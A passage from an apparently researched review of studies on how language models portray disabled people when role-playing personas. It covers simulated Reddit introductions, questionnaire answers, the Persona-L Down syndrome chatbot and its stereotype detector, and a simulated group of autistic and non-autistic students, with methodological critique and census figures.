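| Hardship | frustration, overwhelming, isolated, exhaustion | tired, crying, hell, suicidal |
| Practical matters | technology, accessible, resources, advocacy | doctor, money, lawyer, debt |

In the row on hardship, "frustration" and "overwhelming" are more typical of the simulated posts than of the real ones, which complicates the claim that models leave suffering out. But the models describe difficulty in the vocabulary of an awareness campaign, whereas Reddit users write about rent, paperwork and audiologists. Adding a persona may not make a model's language more concrete, since *Simulating Identity, Propagating Bias* (Sommerauer, Rambelli and Caselli, 2025) found that persona prompts had limited influence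 on how abstract the language was. "Alex" has one of the highest z-scores in the full word list, so the simulated people also seem to share a first name.

Bombieri and colleagues describe a typical plot in the simulated posts, in which a challenge leads to growth and then to acceptance. Gemini's autistic persona finds loud noises overwhelming but is "incredibly proud" and has "unique perspectives and talents". GPT-4o-mini's blind persona is a proud member of an amazing community. A real blind Reddit user wrote about hating every blind classmate at school and eventually realising that the hatred was really self-hatred. That post also describes growth, but it is uncomfortable in a way that none of the published simulated examples are. The researchers give examples of the plot but do not count how often it occurs.

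### "Inspiration porn"

Critics use the term "inspiration porn" for portrayals that present disabled people mainly to motivate or comfort a non-disabled audience. These portrayals typically praise someone's courage in "overcoming" a disability, sometimes when the person has only done something ordinary. One objection to this positive stereotype is that it draws attention to disabled people's effort and away from the conditions they live in. An audience that admires a wheelchair user for struggling up a flight of steps may not think to ask for a ramp. Another objection is that it sets a standard of cheerfulness that somebody in pain or out of work cannot meet.

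The simulated posts use much of the vocabulary, including "inspire", "victory", "battle" and "determination", and GPT-4o-mini's blind persona hopes to "educate, inspire, and share my journey". But counting words can't show whether a post deserves the label. Some disabled people do write about pride, partly to reject pity, and they may be writing for each other. Bombieri and colleagues acknowledge that one person might enjoy being portrayed as a model of resilience while another finds it disrespectful. The problem is easier to see across the whole set of posts. One proud blind woman is a plausible character, but if nearly all the blind people a model invents are proud advocates, readers learn to expect blind people to be like that.

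The pattern also appears in other AI systems. Disability Scoop's *AI Has Ideas About Intellectual Disabilities. It's Not Always Accurate* (2026) describes a newer study in which AI systems were more likely to portray people with intellectual disabilities as a source of inspiration. In the same stories, there was often hesitation about including the person. Persona-L, a chatbot that plays people with Down syndrome, is also constantly cheerful.

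### What disappears when the prompt names a disability

To find out what difference the disability made, Bombieri and colleagues had each model write another 360 posts as just "a person". These were almost all positive too. One generic GPT-4o-mini persona describes a day of espresso, a hike and avocado toast with friends as "pretty fantastic". The cheerfulness therefore comes largely from how these models write in general, not from how they portray disability in particular. Stanford HAI, a research institute, describes a related tendency in a study of personality tests, where models, like people, tend to give the answers that make them look good.

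Bombieri and colleagues suspect that the positivity comes from training on human feedback and from safety measures that discourage anything negative. That is plausible, but they did not test a version of any model without this training.

In all three models, the disabled personas used a slightly larger share of sad words and a slightly smaller share of joyful ones than the generic personas did. Some of this difference may come from naming the condition. EmoLex lists "disability", "blindness", "palsy" and "depression" as emotional words, presumably sad ones, so a persona who mentions blindness while describing a pleasant day would raise the sadness score.

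The personas also differed in topic. Words typical of the disabled personas concerned inclusion, accessibility, strength and advocacy, while those typical of the generic personas concerned work, food, travel and entertainment (for example, "career", "profession", "dinner", "festival" and "adventure"). Two sentences in the paper reverse this, but the word lists are clear.

The evidence is stronger for leisure than for careers. "Hiking" has a z-score of 8.6, "photography" 7.0 and "sourdough" 6.7. "Career" has 2.3, which is weak because the researchers tested so many words that some would pass 1.96 by chance. The list of work words also includes "wait", which probably comes from phrases like "can't wait to connect". "Insert" and "eg" are also typical of the generic posts, which suggests that the models sometimes left blanks for the user to fill in. A blank for a profession would count as talk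 about work.

Length explains some of the difference. Posts by disabled personas averaged 238 tokens (words or pieces of words) and generic ones 178. If a model wrote the same sentence about hiking in both and then added 60 tokens about accessibility, "hiking" would be a quarter less frequent even though the model mentioned it just as many times. Still, the added material is nearly always about disability, and real disabled people have other things to discuss. "Job" is the emotion-linked word that most strongly distinguishes the Reddit posts, often because the users cannot get or keep one, yet work becomes less prominent in the simulated posts when the prompt names a disability.

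### Is the gap about disability or about Reddit?

The depression forum, the most obvious possible source of bias, makes up 16 per cent of the real posts, and personas with depression make up a similar share of the simulated ones, 17 per cent. Removing the forum would not close the gap. Even if all 204 of its posts were negative and showed signs of depression, at least 44 per cent of the remaining real posts would be negative and at least 36 per cent would show signs of depression. None of the 900 simulated posts by personas without depression showed signs of it.

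A more serious problem is that people often post on Reddit because something has gone wrong. The words "advice", "wondering", "vent" and "rant" are all typical of the real posts, even though the forums' stated purpose is sharing experiences and making friends. Bombieri and colleagues point out that the forums are not set up for venting. Selecting posts in which people mention their own disability also leaves out their posts about other things, such as football or cooking. Posts asking strangers for help with a job or a divorce might well be negative about half the time whoever wrote them, so the most helpful comparison would be with Reddit posts by non-disabled people. The researchers did not make it because non-disabled people rarely identify themselves as such.

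The prompt biases the simulated posts in the opposite direction, because it asks for an introduction and few people introduce themselves by saying that they cry every night. The words "hello", "name" and "introduce" are all typical of the simulated posts, so the study partly measures the difference between introducing oneself and asking for help. A fairer test would ask a model to write about a problem for the blindness forum, or compare the simulated introductions with ones written by disabled people.

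The researchers accept that the scoring is crude, but a more careful method would be unlikely to lower the positive share from 97 per cent to 47. The depression classifier is a bigger worry because its developers built it for posts written by people, and it could miss despair in a model's tidy prose.

Nobody with a disability judged the posts, so the study doesn't show whether disabled readers would find them false, insulting or recognisable. The workshop paper also notes that some of the Reddit posters could be bots or people pretending to be disabled.

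The choice of human text strongly affects the comparison. When Wang and colleagues asked about race, their models made life sound harder than members of the groups said it was. Bombieri and colleagues' models made life with a disability sound easier than it does on Reddit. The two studies covered different identities and models, but they also drew on people writing for different reasons. Wang and colleagues paid survey participants to answer a question, while the Reddit users chose to write. Bombieri and colleagues sometimes treat the forums as a picture of disabled life in general, and conclude that disabled people live "very negative experiences". A model trained to match that picture would confirm the negative beliefs that blindfolded students already tend to hold about blind people.

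The findings about the models are better supported than the findings about people. Given only a diagnosis, all three models wrote upbeat introductions almost regardless of the persona, and two of them rarely made a depressed persona sound depressed. The models also made disability a main subject of the posts, at the expense of ordinary pleasures. The size of the gap between simulated and real posts is not a reliable measure of how wrong the models were, and newer models might behave differently.

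### Disabled personas on a questionnaire

The same research group got much less cheerful answers when it switched to a questionnaire. In *Mining Impersonification Bias in LLMs via Survey Filling*, Bombieri and Rospocher (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 to act as a person living in the United States and answer 13 multiple-choice questions about themselves. Each model completed the questionnaire 200 times for each kind of person, in separate conversations.

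When the prompt gave no further details, the models usually answered as a white, American-born professional in their early thirties with a degree, a full-time job and no disability. Gemma 3 produced only seven different completed questionnaires in 200 attempts. Adding "You are a person with a disability" to the prompt changed the answers more than any other identity tested, including African American and Asian. The disabled personas were older, mostly female, less educated and more often divorced. They generally worked fewer hours, earned less and were less satisfied with life. The average life satisfaction of Gemma 3's personas fell from 7.4 out of 10 to 4.3.

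Both studies tested GPT-4o-mini. When it role-played a disabled person, almost all its posts were positive, yet its questionnaire answers indicated lower satisfaction than those it gave as a generic persona. Its portrayal of disabled life is evidently inconsistent across formats, so a developer who tests only one format could correct the wrong fault.

Bombieri and Rospocher describe the disabled personas' lower education and income as stereotypical, but they compared the personas with official figures only on age, sex and ethnicity. Most of the differences they found also exist in the American population. The figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *People with a Disability* (2026), except for income, which comes from a 2022 Census Bureau survey.

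| | With a disability | Without a disability |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree or higher (25 and over) | 24% | 42% |
| In work (ages 16 to 64) | 38.1% | 74.8% |
| Part-time, among those in work | 30% | 17% |
| Aged 65 or over (of those 16 and over) | 50% | 18% |
| Median personal income | $18,000 | $39,140 |

The models also moved some disabled personas into self-employment, which is more common among disabled workers than among others (9.1 per cent against 5.9). They made nearly all their disabled personas female, but women are only 53 per cent of disabled Americans aged 16 and over. Bombieri and Rospocher note that some research has found higher divorce rates in households affected by disability, though not consistently. They give no life-satisfaction figure for real disabled people to compare with Gemma 3's 4.3.

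### When a true difference becomes a stereotype

A group statistic describes how common a trait is among many people, but a single persona either has the trait or doesn't. Since three-quarters of disabled Americans over 25 don't have a degree, one disabled persona without a degree is not a mistake.

A model that gives every persona the most likely employment status will misrepresent disabled people as a group, even though each persona is plausible. If it invents 100 disabled people of working age this way, none of them will have a job, although about 38 should. The generic personas add to the error, because most of the models gave them a degree every time, although only 42 per cent of non-disabled Americans have one. If a model always gives a generic person a degree and never gives a disabled person one, it turns a real difference of 18 percentage points into a difference of 100.

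Choosing the most likely answer to every question also produces a person unlike most disabled people. About 76 per cent of disabled adults have no degree, 62 per cent of those of working age have no job and 53 per cent are women. If these traits were independent, only a quarter of disabled people would have all three (0.76 × 0.62 × 0.53 ≈ 0.25). The traits aren't independent, and the age ranges differ slightly, but people with all three are still clearly a minority.

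A statistic can also become a stereotype when the model applies it to the wrong person. Only 22.8 per cent of disabled Americans aged 16 and over have jobs, but this is partly because half of them are 65 or older, so the figure doesn't show how likely a blind 30-year-old is to have one. According to the Census Bureau's *Anniversary of Americans with Disabilities Act* (2026), disabled people who had any earnings earned a median of $34,114 in 2024. A model that has given its persona a job should therefore base the persona's income on people with earnings, not on all disabled people. Adding detail to a persona does not always remove the gap between disabled and non-disabled people, however. Disabled graduates are still less likely to be employed than other graduates, and a persona who never met any barriers would also be unrealistic.

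A model can give blind personas an accurate employment rate and still essentialise them if it presents unemployment as simply part of being blind. A blind persona may be unemployed because employers rejected her or because the application form didn't work with her screen reader.

A developer could reduce the statistical errors by drawing each persona's age, education and job at random from census tables and putting them in the prompt, so that the group would match the census proportions. The personas would still sound alike, since Xiao and colleagues' models produced very similar characters even when given 26 attributes for each.

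These averages don't justify guesses about a real person. *Who's Asking?* (2025) sets out a test for such guesses, in which models infer a user's education and socio-economic status from a question that may or may not mention a disability. If a deaf engineer asks a chatbot for career advice, a model that assumes she has the average education and income for disabled people could give her worse advice, even though the average is correct.

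## Persona-L: a chatbot that plays people with Down syndrome

Persona-L is a web tool from Northeastern University. Users fill in a form and then chat with an invented person who has Down syndrome, the most common genetic cause of intellectual disability. The tool draws on stories about real people because people with the same diagnosis can differ so much that the diagnosis alone gives a model little information. Caregivers and professionals who tried Persona-L accepted most of its statements about daily life, but many doubted that anyone with Down syndrome would phrase them that way. Neither of the two studies of the tool recruited people with Down syndrome to judge it.

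### From a form to a conversation

Sun, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Persona-L has Entered the Chat*, built the tool for designers and students who cannot easily interview people with Down syndrome. The user enters the persona's age, occupation and medical condition and picks employment, education or family as the theme. The next page lists abilities related to that theme, each with "drivers" that help and "blockers" that get in the way. For memory at work, picture labels on storage boxes are a driver and complex information is a blocker. Hovering over either shows a short first-person story. The user then selects the abilities and supports the persona should have, and the chat begins.

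For each message, Persona-L uses retrieval-augmented generation to add extracts from 80 real people's stories to a prompt that also contains the persona's profile and the conversation so far. GPT-4o mini then writes the reply. Sun and colleagues gathered the stories by hand from YouTube and Down syndrome organisations' websites. Their sample entry, from a page of "success stories", describes a 40-year-old man who is president of a restaurant and cannot read or drive. They also looked for occasions when people had outperformed the average person, so the collection probably leans towards unusually successful lives.

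### Why abilities come first

The order of the pages follows the ability-based approach to design personas. Sun and colleagues expected this approach to reduce stereotypes and to match how people see themselves. For the second claim, they cite research on personas of Deaf and hard-of-hearing people, which is weak evidence about people with Down syndrome. A better, practical argument is that a designer can work out what to build from "remembers instructions with picture labels" but not from "has a poor memory".

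The sample prompts undo some of this. One casts the model as Emily, a school assistant who is passionate about her job "despite your condition", which again presents her condition as a deficit. Another describes a woman "bursting with enthusiasm and confidence". The persona on the memory page claims "exceptional memory skills". A model given these instructions will sound cheerful and impressive whatever the retrieved stories contain.

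### Six designers

Sun and colleagues tested the tool with four designers, a lecturer and a product manager. Each chose a design task, such as helping someone look for work, and built a persona. They each tried to find at least two problems and two design opportunities.

Participants liked being able to ask questions at any stage of a project, and several felt more connected to a persona they could talk to. One designer said the persona felt like a real person because it asked questions back. The lecturer thought someone who had never used a chatbot could take the persona, Devin, for a real person, but also noticed "big words" for a 15-year-old. The product manager wanted a persona who complained more, because designers can learn from complaints what to fix. Personas with the same age and job seemed very alike. Several participants wanted to know where the information came from.

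This is reasonable evidence that designers find Persona-L engaging, but little evidence that it is accurate, since nobody compared its answers with those of people with Down syndrome. Sun and colleagues do not recommend the tool when designers have ethical access to real people, but part of its appeal was that it avoided the trouble of arranging that access. The lecturer mentioned the extra accommodations that a session with disabled participants would need.

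### Right facts, wrong voice

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas*, showed a later version to ten people who knew the condition much better. Seven were parents or siblings of someone with Down syndrome, one of them also a speech pathologist. The others were a life-skills teacher, an occupational therapist and a special education assistant. Each participant created three personas, questioned one at length and discussed it in an interview. They also rated the persona on six statements, but the paper gives no scores.

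Most found the content broadly accurate. The occupational therapist recognised the visual schedules, checklists and social skills groups, and the education assistant thought a remark about Taylor Swift was realistic. A woman whose stepbrother has Down syndrome said he likes helping with the cooking, as the persona claimed to, but would never announce it and just goes to the kitchen when somebody suggests it. One mother found the content correct but narrow, as though the tool had "scraped websites that talk about Down syndrome".

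The way the persona spoke drew much stronger criticism. The life-skills teacher said it sounded like someone applying for a job. It always answered, explained the answer and then asked a question. This overlaps with the habit that had made the persona feel human to a designer in the first study, who was comparing it with ChatGPT. The teacher was comparing it with people she had taught for 12 years.

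She also said the speech was "at least three standard deviations higher" than was realistic, and that many people with Down syndrome lack the breath control for long sentences. Nobody measured the difference, so the figure is best read as emphasis, and breath control matters less in a typed chat. But others agreed that the speech was too advanced, and suggested that a real answer might be just "we play basketball".

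Participants also objected to the persona's cheerfulness, which dominated the simulated Reddit posts too. "Everything has an exclamation point," the stepsister said. A mother complained that the persona kept returning to music, dancing and family support without ever mentioning a struggle. Several participants considered the cheerfulness itself a stereotype, because it implies that people with Down syndrome have only one emotion. Retrieval could do little about this, since a true fact about visual schedules can still be phrased too cheerfully.

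### An age limit and a list of jobs

Some of the stereotypes came from the form. The age menu stopped at 40 because the stories covered people aged 10 to 40, but participants took it to mean that people with Down syndrome die young. The stepsister objected that they can live into their forties and sometimes their fifties, but this is also out of date. *Quality of life in adults with Down syndrome* (Ijezie, Healy and colleagues, 2023) reports that average life expectancy is now over 60.

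Participants disagreed about the jobs. The stepsister thought only a "very high functioning" person could be a waiter or a customer service professional, and a mother said that most people with Down syndrome go to day programmes after school and never hold a job. Another mother said it was a stereotype that people with Down syndrome can only sweep floors or pour coffee.

There is some evidence for each side. *Description of Daily Living Skills and Independence* (Krell, Haugen and colleagues, 2021) reports that adult patients at a Down syndrome clinic in Massachusetts were most often in a day programme. Most adults in the studies that Ijezie and colleagues reviewed had work, usually for low pay and often in sheltered workshops or as kitchen porters. A waiter with Down syndrome is therefore a plausible persona, but a set of personas who all have ordinary jobs would be misleading. The menu could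 also offer day programmes and sheltered work.

More importantly, the form has no field for how the person communicates. The occupational therapist had taught some students who spoke in one or two words and others who were far more verbal. The age and occupation fields don't distinguish between these students, and the model makes every persona fluent.

### The stereotype detector

Wu and colleagues also added software that checks each sentence a persona produces. It highlights suspected stereotypes and displays a confidence score and an explanation from GPT-4, but leaves the text unchanged for the user to judge.

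To train it, the researchers took a public collection of sentences labelled as gender stereotypes, profession stereotypes or neutral. The collection had no category for Down syndrome, so they prepared 30 sentences about family, education and employment, using lists of myths from Down syndrome organisations. Three people labelled these sentences as stereotyped or neutral, with good agreement. GPT-4 then generated 500 more sentences from the 30, and the researchers checked a sample of its labels.

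They trained four small language models on the combined data and dropped the weakest. The software labels each sentence using the votes and confidence of the other three, ELECTRA, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. This combination labelled 82 per cent of the test sentences correctly, compared with about 50 per cent for calling every sentence neutral. ELECTRA alone scored 83 per cent, so voting did not improve accuracy.

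Some of the labels are doubtful. The paper's examples of stereotypes include "The opera singer on stage was loud" and a sentence about a grandmother with wise words to share. The detector's score of 82 per cent measures its agreement with labels like these.

| Label | Test sentences | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 896 | 82% |
| Profession stereotype | 647 | 80% |
| Gender stereotype | 218 | not reported |
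| Down syndrome stereotype | 34 | 99% |
| Sum of the rows | 1,795 | |
| Total stated in the paper | 1,769 | |

The counts add up to 26 more than the stated total, and the paper does not explain why. This hardly affects the overall accuracy. It could matter for the smallest category, but the F1 score itself puts a limit on the error there. F1 combines missed stereotypes and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × caught ÷ (2 × caught + missed + false alarms).

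If the detector caught 33 of the 34 sentences with no false alarms, F1 would be 66 ÷ 67, or 99 per cent. With two mistakes it would fall to 97 per cent. A score of 99 per cent therefore means a single mistake and at least 33 correct catches, so nearly all the surplus sentences must be in other rows.

Even a much larger test of this kind would provide little evidence about Persona-L, because GPT-4 wrote 500 of the 530 sentences about Down syndrome. If the researchers split them at random, about 32 of the 34 Down syndrome sentences in the test set were GPT-4's, and many were probably very similar to sentences the detector had trained on. Most of the other test sentences had nothing to do with Down syndrome, so a detector could do very well by recognising the topic and GPT-4's phrasing, without learning what makes a sentence a stereotype.

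Every persona in Persona-L has Down syndrome, so recognising the topic does not help the detector pick out which sentences to flag. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the detector performed worse there and flagged sentences that seemed neutral. They had the participants review its flags but do not report how often the participants agreed with them.

The detector also checks one sentence at a time, so it can miss the stereotype that bothered participants most, which builds up over a conversation. The paper gives "She has a great sense of humor and loves making others laugh" as an example of a neutral sentence. That label is fair for the sentence alone, but many such sentences together create the character participants objected to.

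Wu and colleagues used the same detector to test whether retrieval reduces stereotyping. GPT-4o and Persona-L played the same personas and answered the same questions, which gave 864 pairs of answers. The average stereotype probability was 34.9 per cent for GPT-4o and 33.6 per cent for Persona-L. The difference is statistically significant because there were so many pairs, but it is only about 0.07 standard deviations, and the detector misclassifies neutral sentences.

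### Caregivers as proxies

Wu and colleagues relied on caregivers because people who have known someone with Down syndrome for years can notice subtle errors that an outsider would miss. They add that some people with Down syndrome cannot give direct feedback, and that research shows that caregivers are accurate proxies. They also cite the difficulty of getting consent from and communicating with people with intellectual disabilities, though they want future versions to include them.

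The research they cite doesn't support so much confidence. In *Parent proxy-report of their children's health-related quality of life*, Varni, Limbers and Burwinkle (2007) analysed questionnaires about 13,878 children. They found that parents' answers were consistent with each other and distinguished healthy children from chronically ill ones. They did not compare these answers with the children's own, so a parent who consistently underestimated a child's happiness could pass both tests. They call the child's own report the standard and describe proxy answers as "not equivalent" to it. They list no separate group of children with Down syndrome.

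Direct comparisons show partial agreement. *Quality of Life Outcomes in a Community Cohort of Adults* reports a correlation of 0.80 between the ratings of Irish adults with intellectual disabilities and those of proxies who answered about them. The correlation was 0.91 for independence but 0.69 for wellbeing. Ratings can also correlate highly and still differ by a constant amount. If every proxy gave a rating exactly ten points too low, the correlation would be perfect.

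Ijezie and colleagues reviewed 39 studies of adults with Down syndrome and concluded that they rate their lives higher than their proxies do. The main disagreement was over independence, which younger adults in particular felt their caregivers restricted. In one study, adults were more likely than their proxies to name friends and colleagues as part of their social network, while the proxies were more likely to name paid staff and organisations. A persona corrected by caregivers may therefore talk about its support worker when a real person would have talked about a friend.

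Asking caregivers to imagine the person's answer may not be enough to fix this. In *Examining interrater agreement between self-report and proxy-report responses*, relatives of 63 people in aged care answered once with their own opinion and once as they thought the resident would. The residents' ratings were higher than both. Participants in the Persona-L study, which concerned a different population, moved between the same two viewpoints. The stepsister said of one of the persona's recommendations, "The down person would never say this, but this is actually the right advice."

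Her first phrase also generalises about everyone with the condition. The speech pathologist, whose brother has Down syndrome, said that teamwork was "never strong" in the children she had worked with, and that she never thought of her clients or her brother as good advocates for themselves. She was describing her own experience, but Ijezie and colleagues found studies in which adults with Down syndrome spoke up for themselves and their peers. A developer who removed advocacy from the list of abilities on her advice would replace a flattering stereotype with one that understates what some people with Down syndrome can do.

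Happiness is harder to settle. *New Challenges with Treatment Advances in Newborn Infants with Genetic Disorders* describes an American survey in which 99 per cent of people with Down syndrome aged 12 and over said they were happy with their lives. *A person-centered approach to home and community-based services outcome measurement* explains that people with intellectual disabilities may tend to choose agreeable answers, so the true figure could be lower. But only 4 per cent said they were sad about their lives, and people who agreed with everything would presumably have agreed with that too. The caregivers could still be right about the persona, because someone who is happy with their life can be bored by school, anxious about a parent's illness or annoyed at being interviewed.

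*Characterisation of Quality of Life and Its Utility as a Descriptor* accepts proxies for people with profound intellectual disabilities, who cannot report on their own lives, but notes that for the same reason there is no way to show which proxies are accurate. A fluent chatbot does not portray this group, and many other people can be asked directly. In 28 of the 39 studies that Ijezie and colleagues reviewed, adults with Down syndrome gave at least some of the answers themselves, and researchers have used photographs and other visual aids to make such interviews easier. Some adults with Down syndrome could therefore have told Wu and colleagues whether Persona-L sounded like them.

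### Imitate the person or quote the caregiver?

Wu and colleagues propose two future versions of the tool. One would imitate the rhythm and brevity of real speech so that new teachers and therapists could practise with it. The other would present the views of caregivers or therapists, because designers might find realistic speech hard to interpret. They discuss this as a choice between authenticity and accessibility, and do not mention that the first version might come across as mockery.

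The risk depends on what the model imitates. Shorter answers, ordinary words and an occasional bad mood would address most of the participants' complaints, and none of these is specific to Down syndrome. Deliberate grammatical mistakes or a spelled-out speech impediment would be much closer to the imitations that people with Down syndrome may have heard from bullies. These would also rely on an assumption about how people with Down syndrome talk, when the participants' main point was that there is no single way. A trainee who practised with such a chatbot might learn to expect people with Down syndrome to talk like that. People with Down syndrome can best judge where imitation becomes insulting, but nobody has asked them about Persona-L.

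A caregiver persona avoids impersonating someone with Down syndrome and makes the source of the advice clearer. Persona-L already gives much of the advice a parent or therapist would give, but in the voice of a person with Down syndrome, which may be why the stepsister found the advice right but the speaker unbelievable. Labelling the advice as a caregiver's view would correct that. It would also leave people with Down syndrome out of the conversation, so designers would hear only the caregiver's view on independence, where the two groups disagree most. A team designing a travel app could build a good tool for tracking an adult son but nothing that helps him catch the bus alone.

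The tool could also show the stories it retrieves. Several designers in the first study had asked for sources, and with a named person's own account they could read that person's words instead of an imitation. However, some of the 80 stories are probably told by someone other than the person they describe. The people who told their own stories did so on advocacy sites and YouTube, not for a design tool, so the developers should ask their permission before showing them.

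## Autistic characters in a simulated student group and in a training tool

Three autistic students advised the developers of NeuroBridge, a tool in which non-autistic people practise chatting with a direct, literal-minded character. By contrast, nobody with Down syndrome judged Persona-L. The students corrected some of the character's behaviour during development, but they had less influence over what the model wrote in each new conversation and none over what users concluded from it. An experiment with simulated students suggests what a model writes when a developer adds little more than the word "autistic" to a character's profile.

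### One word in a profile

In *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations*, Park, Beltran and colleagues (2026) investigated GPT-4o-mini's assumptions about autism. They used Generative Agents, software from 2023 that puts characters in a small virtual town, gives each one a memory and a daily plan, and has a language model write what they do and say. They gave four students from the same dormitory (Alex, Ayesha, Maria and Wolfgang) a group assignment, with four hours to agree on a topic and format and finish the work.

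In each run, the researchers added "autistic" to one student's list of traits, alongside words such as "curious" and "determined", and told the other three about it. Each student had the label in 30 of the 120 runs, so that the effект of one character's personality wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of autism. The students talked in pairs whenever they came close to each other, which produced 890 conversations. After each conversation, GPT-4o-mini answered questions as each of the two students. It also generated the conversations, so a student's "difficulties" are only what the model generated for that character.

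One question, which did not mention autism, asked whether a student had experienced specific difficulties with the other student. Non-autistic students reported difficulties with the autistic student 58 per cent of the time and with each other 43 per cent of the time. All but one of the other questions mentioned autism, and two of them covered both directions.

| | Non-autistic student, about the autistic one | Autistic student, about a non-autistic one |
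|---|---|---|
| Treated the other differently because the other is (or isn't) autistic | 77% | 39% |
| Had difficulties because the other is (or isn't) autistic | 35% | 76% |

The autistic students nevertheless seemed content. On average, they rated their treatment 9.2 out of 10, and rated how differently the others treated them for being autistic at only 2.2 out of 10. The others also don't seem to have avoided them because of the label. The autistic student took part in 443 of the 890 conversations, almost exactly half, which matches the share of possible pairs that include that student.

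### The double empathy problem

Park and colleagues interpret these answers using the "double empathy problem", an idea from Milton's *On the Ontological Status of Autism* (2012). Psychologists have usually attributed failed conversations between autistic and non-autistic people to the autistic person's supposed inability to work out what others think. Milton, who is autistic, objects that non-autistic people are often just as wrong about what autistic people think. Milton therefore locates the failure in the interaction, calling it "a disjuncture in reciprocity between two differently disposed social actors". Such failures are routine for autistic people but unusual for everyone else, so autistic people have more need to understand the majority and may understand it better than it understands them.

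Park and colleagues found a much more one-sided picture in the model's written explanations from 36 of the runs. The non-autistic students offer patience and reassurance, check on the autistic student's progress and break down complicated ideas. One explanation describes this support as "often necessary when communicating with someone on the autism spectrum". The autistic students are grateful, or take a point off because nobody acknowledged their needs enough. Maria gives a good rating partly because the others treat her "as an equal member of the group", which presents equal treatment as an achievement. In another run, a messy table with papers and coffee cups might overwhelm Alex, though the mess never bothers a non-autistic student. Park and colleagues conclude that the model portrays autistic people as socially dependent, which is a deficit view.

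### Does the model really hold a deficit view?

The percentages alone don't show it. Taken literally, the bottom row of the table shows the model blaming a partner for *not* being autistic about twice as often as for being autistic. That is closer to Milton's view than to the one he criticises.

The explanations are better evidence for the researchers' reading, because the problem in them usually lies with the autistic student. Ayesha, for instance, "might find it challenging to navigate social cues". But in one explanation, the problem is that non-autistic people can misinterpret or overlook Maria's need for clarity, which is consistent with Milton's view.

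The published explanations also often use "may", "might" and "could". Many describe what could go wrong for an autistic person in a group, rather than what went wrong in the conversation that had just ended. The 76 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how often the simulated conversations broke down.

Several questions were leading. Everyone in the simulation knew who was autistic, and asking whether Maria treated Wolfgang differently because of his autism gives the model a cause to elaborate on. GPT-4o-mini also reported difficulties in 43 per cent of the answers about pairs with no autistic member. A useful control would have been to label one student left-handed and ask the same questions. If the others had also claimed to treat that student differently most of the time, we could learn little about autism from the 77 per cent figure.

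The wording probably also explains part of the odd contrast between the 77 per cent and the autistic students' 2.2 out of 10. The top of their scale meant treatment that was "significantly different, discriminatory towards autism", so a student who had received extra help and liked it could reasonably choose a low number.

The gap between 58 and 43 per cent is harder to dismiss, because that question was the same for everyone and did not mention autism. The researchers' test treats all 1,336 answers as independent, although answers from the same run share a history. But the test statistic is about seven times the usual threshold for significance, so the dependence would have to be very strong to explain the result. The two-way questions are also fairly good evidence, since their wording was parallel. However, only one student in each run had a label, so the model had much more material for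 explaining what was special about that student.

Counting support as a symptom of bias is also a problem. Park and colleagues treat Wolfgang's effort to be clear with Maria as a sign of bias, yet NeuroBridge exists to teach non-autistic people to make that effort. Their objection makes more sense when applied to the whole set of explanations, in which the autistic students receive a great deal of help and seldom seem to give any, and nobody suggests that the other students' vagueness might be the problem.

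### What happens in real groups

Park and colleagues did not compare the simulation with human groups, but another experiment had a similar set-up. In *Rapport in same and mixed neurotype groups of autistic and non-autistic adults*, Foster, Ackerman and colleagues (2025) put 143 adults into 36 groups, nearly all of four people, and had them build a tower from wooden blocks. Participants knew how many autistic people were in their group but not who they were. Afterwards they rated how enjoyable, easy, successful, friendly and awkward the session had been. The table gives the estimated average totals, out of 500.

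| Diagnosis of the other three | Autistic participants | Non-autistic participants |
|---|---|---|
| All the same as the participant's | 415 | 415 |
| Two the same, one different | 390 | 418 |
| All different | 339 | 424 |

Going by the human figures, the only autistic member of a group like the simulated one would be at 339 and the other three members at 418. A model that gives the autistic student a harder time than the others is therefore not obviously wrong. The rating of 9.2 out of 10 for treatment looks more positive than the human figures, but the two measures differ, and a person can find a conversation awkward and still feel well treated.

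These estimates are uncertain because only seven groups had a lone autistic member. The difference in pattern between the two columns was statistically significant for ease and enjoyment but not for the total score.

The results for the double empathy problem are mixed. Autistic people got on as well with each other as non-autistic people did, which is difficult to explain if autism is simply a social deficit. But Foster and colleagues had also expected a lone non-autistic person to struggle among three autistic people, and this didn't happen. *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (Crompton, Foster and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, had 311 people pass stories along chains. An earlier study of 72 people had found that mixed chains lost more of the story than chains of only autistic or only non-autistic people, but the larger study found no such difference.

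Psychologists also disagree about whether the theory is ready for practical use. Livingston and colleagues (2024), in *The double empathy problem*, argue that its supporters define it poorly and confuse it with other concepts, and advise against applying it until the research improves. Bollen and van Grunsven (2025), in *In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem Hypothesis*, reply that the deficit theory has the same faults. They cite a review that found 31 different conceptions of empathy in autism research, and argue that many empathy tests only measure the ways non-autistic people show it. Their complaint about double standards is fair, but it doesn't make the newer theory's predictions more accurate. Bollen and van Grunsven also suggest that difficulties between two autistic people need not count against the theory, because both may have absorbed the majority's habits. That may be true,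 but it makes the theory harder to test.

Milton's idea is useful for noticing when a model's output puts all the blame on one side, but it is not an established description of how groups of autistic and non-autistic people behave. Park and colleagues want developers to build it into language models. For example, a chatbot that mentions autistic people's preference for clarity would also mention non-autistic people's habit of hinting. That particular change seems harmless even if the theory is only partly right.

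### Auditing assumptions and measuring accuracy

Park and colleagues say they were auditing the model's assumptions, not testing whether it can portray autistic people accurately. They studied only GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, and recommend repeating the experiment with newer ones. The portrayal was unreliable in other respects too, as the model often called Alex "he" although the profiles said Alex was non-binary.

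*Navigating Mixed-Neurotype Dialogue* (Miller, Conner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 154 autistic adults' answers to a survey about conversation. Most said that their surroundings affected how they communicated, and that loud or unpredictable places often made it harder. The model's assumption that a chaotic room would be difficult for an autistic student therefore has some basis, but it becomes a stereotype when the model applies it to every autistic student, whatever happened in the room.

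Measuring accuracy requires records of real people talking. *TD-DPO* (2026) describes a simulator of autistic children built from 29 conversations with eight children. The developers used about four-fifths of the data to write a profile of each child and kept the rest for testing. They judged the simulator realistic because most of its dialogues matched autistic characteristics. This is more than Park and colleagues attempted, but the test set is tiny, and a caricature with every textbook trait could also match those characteristics. The developers encouraged such caricature by instructing the simulator to include "common repetitive behaviors, interests, and social difficulties".

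### A conversation with Julia

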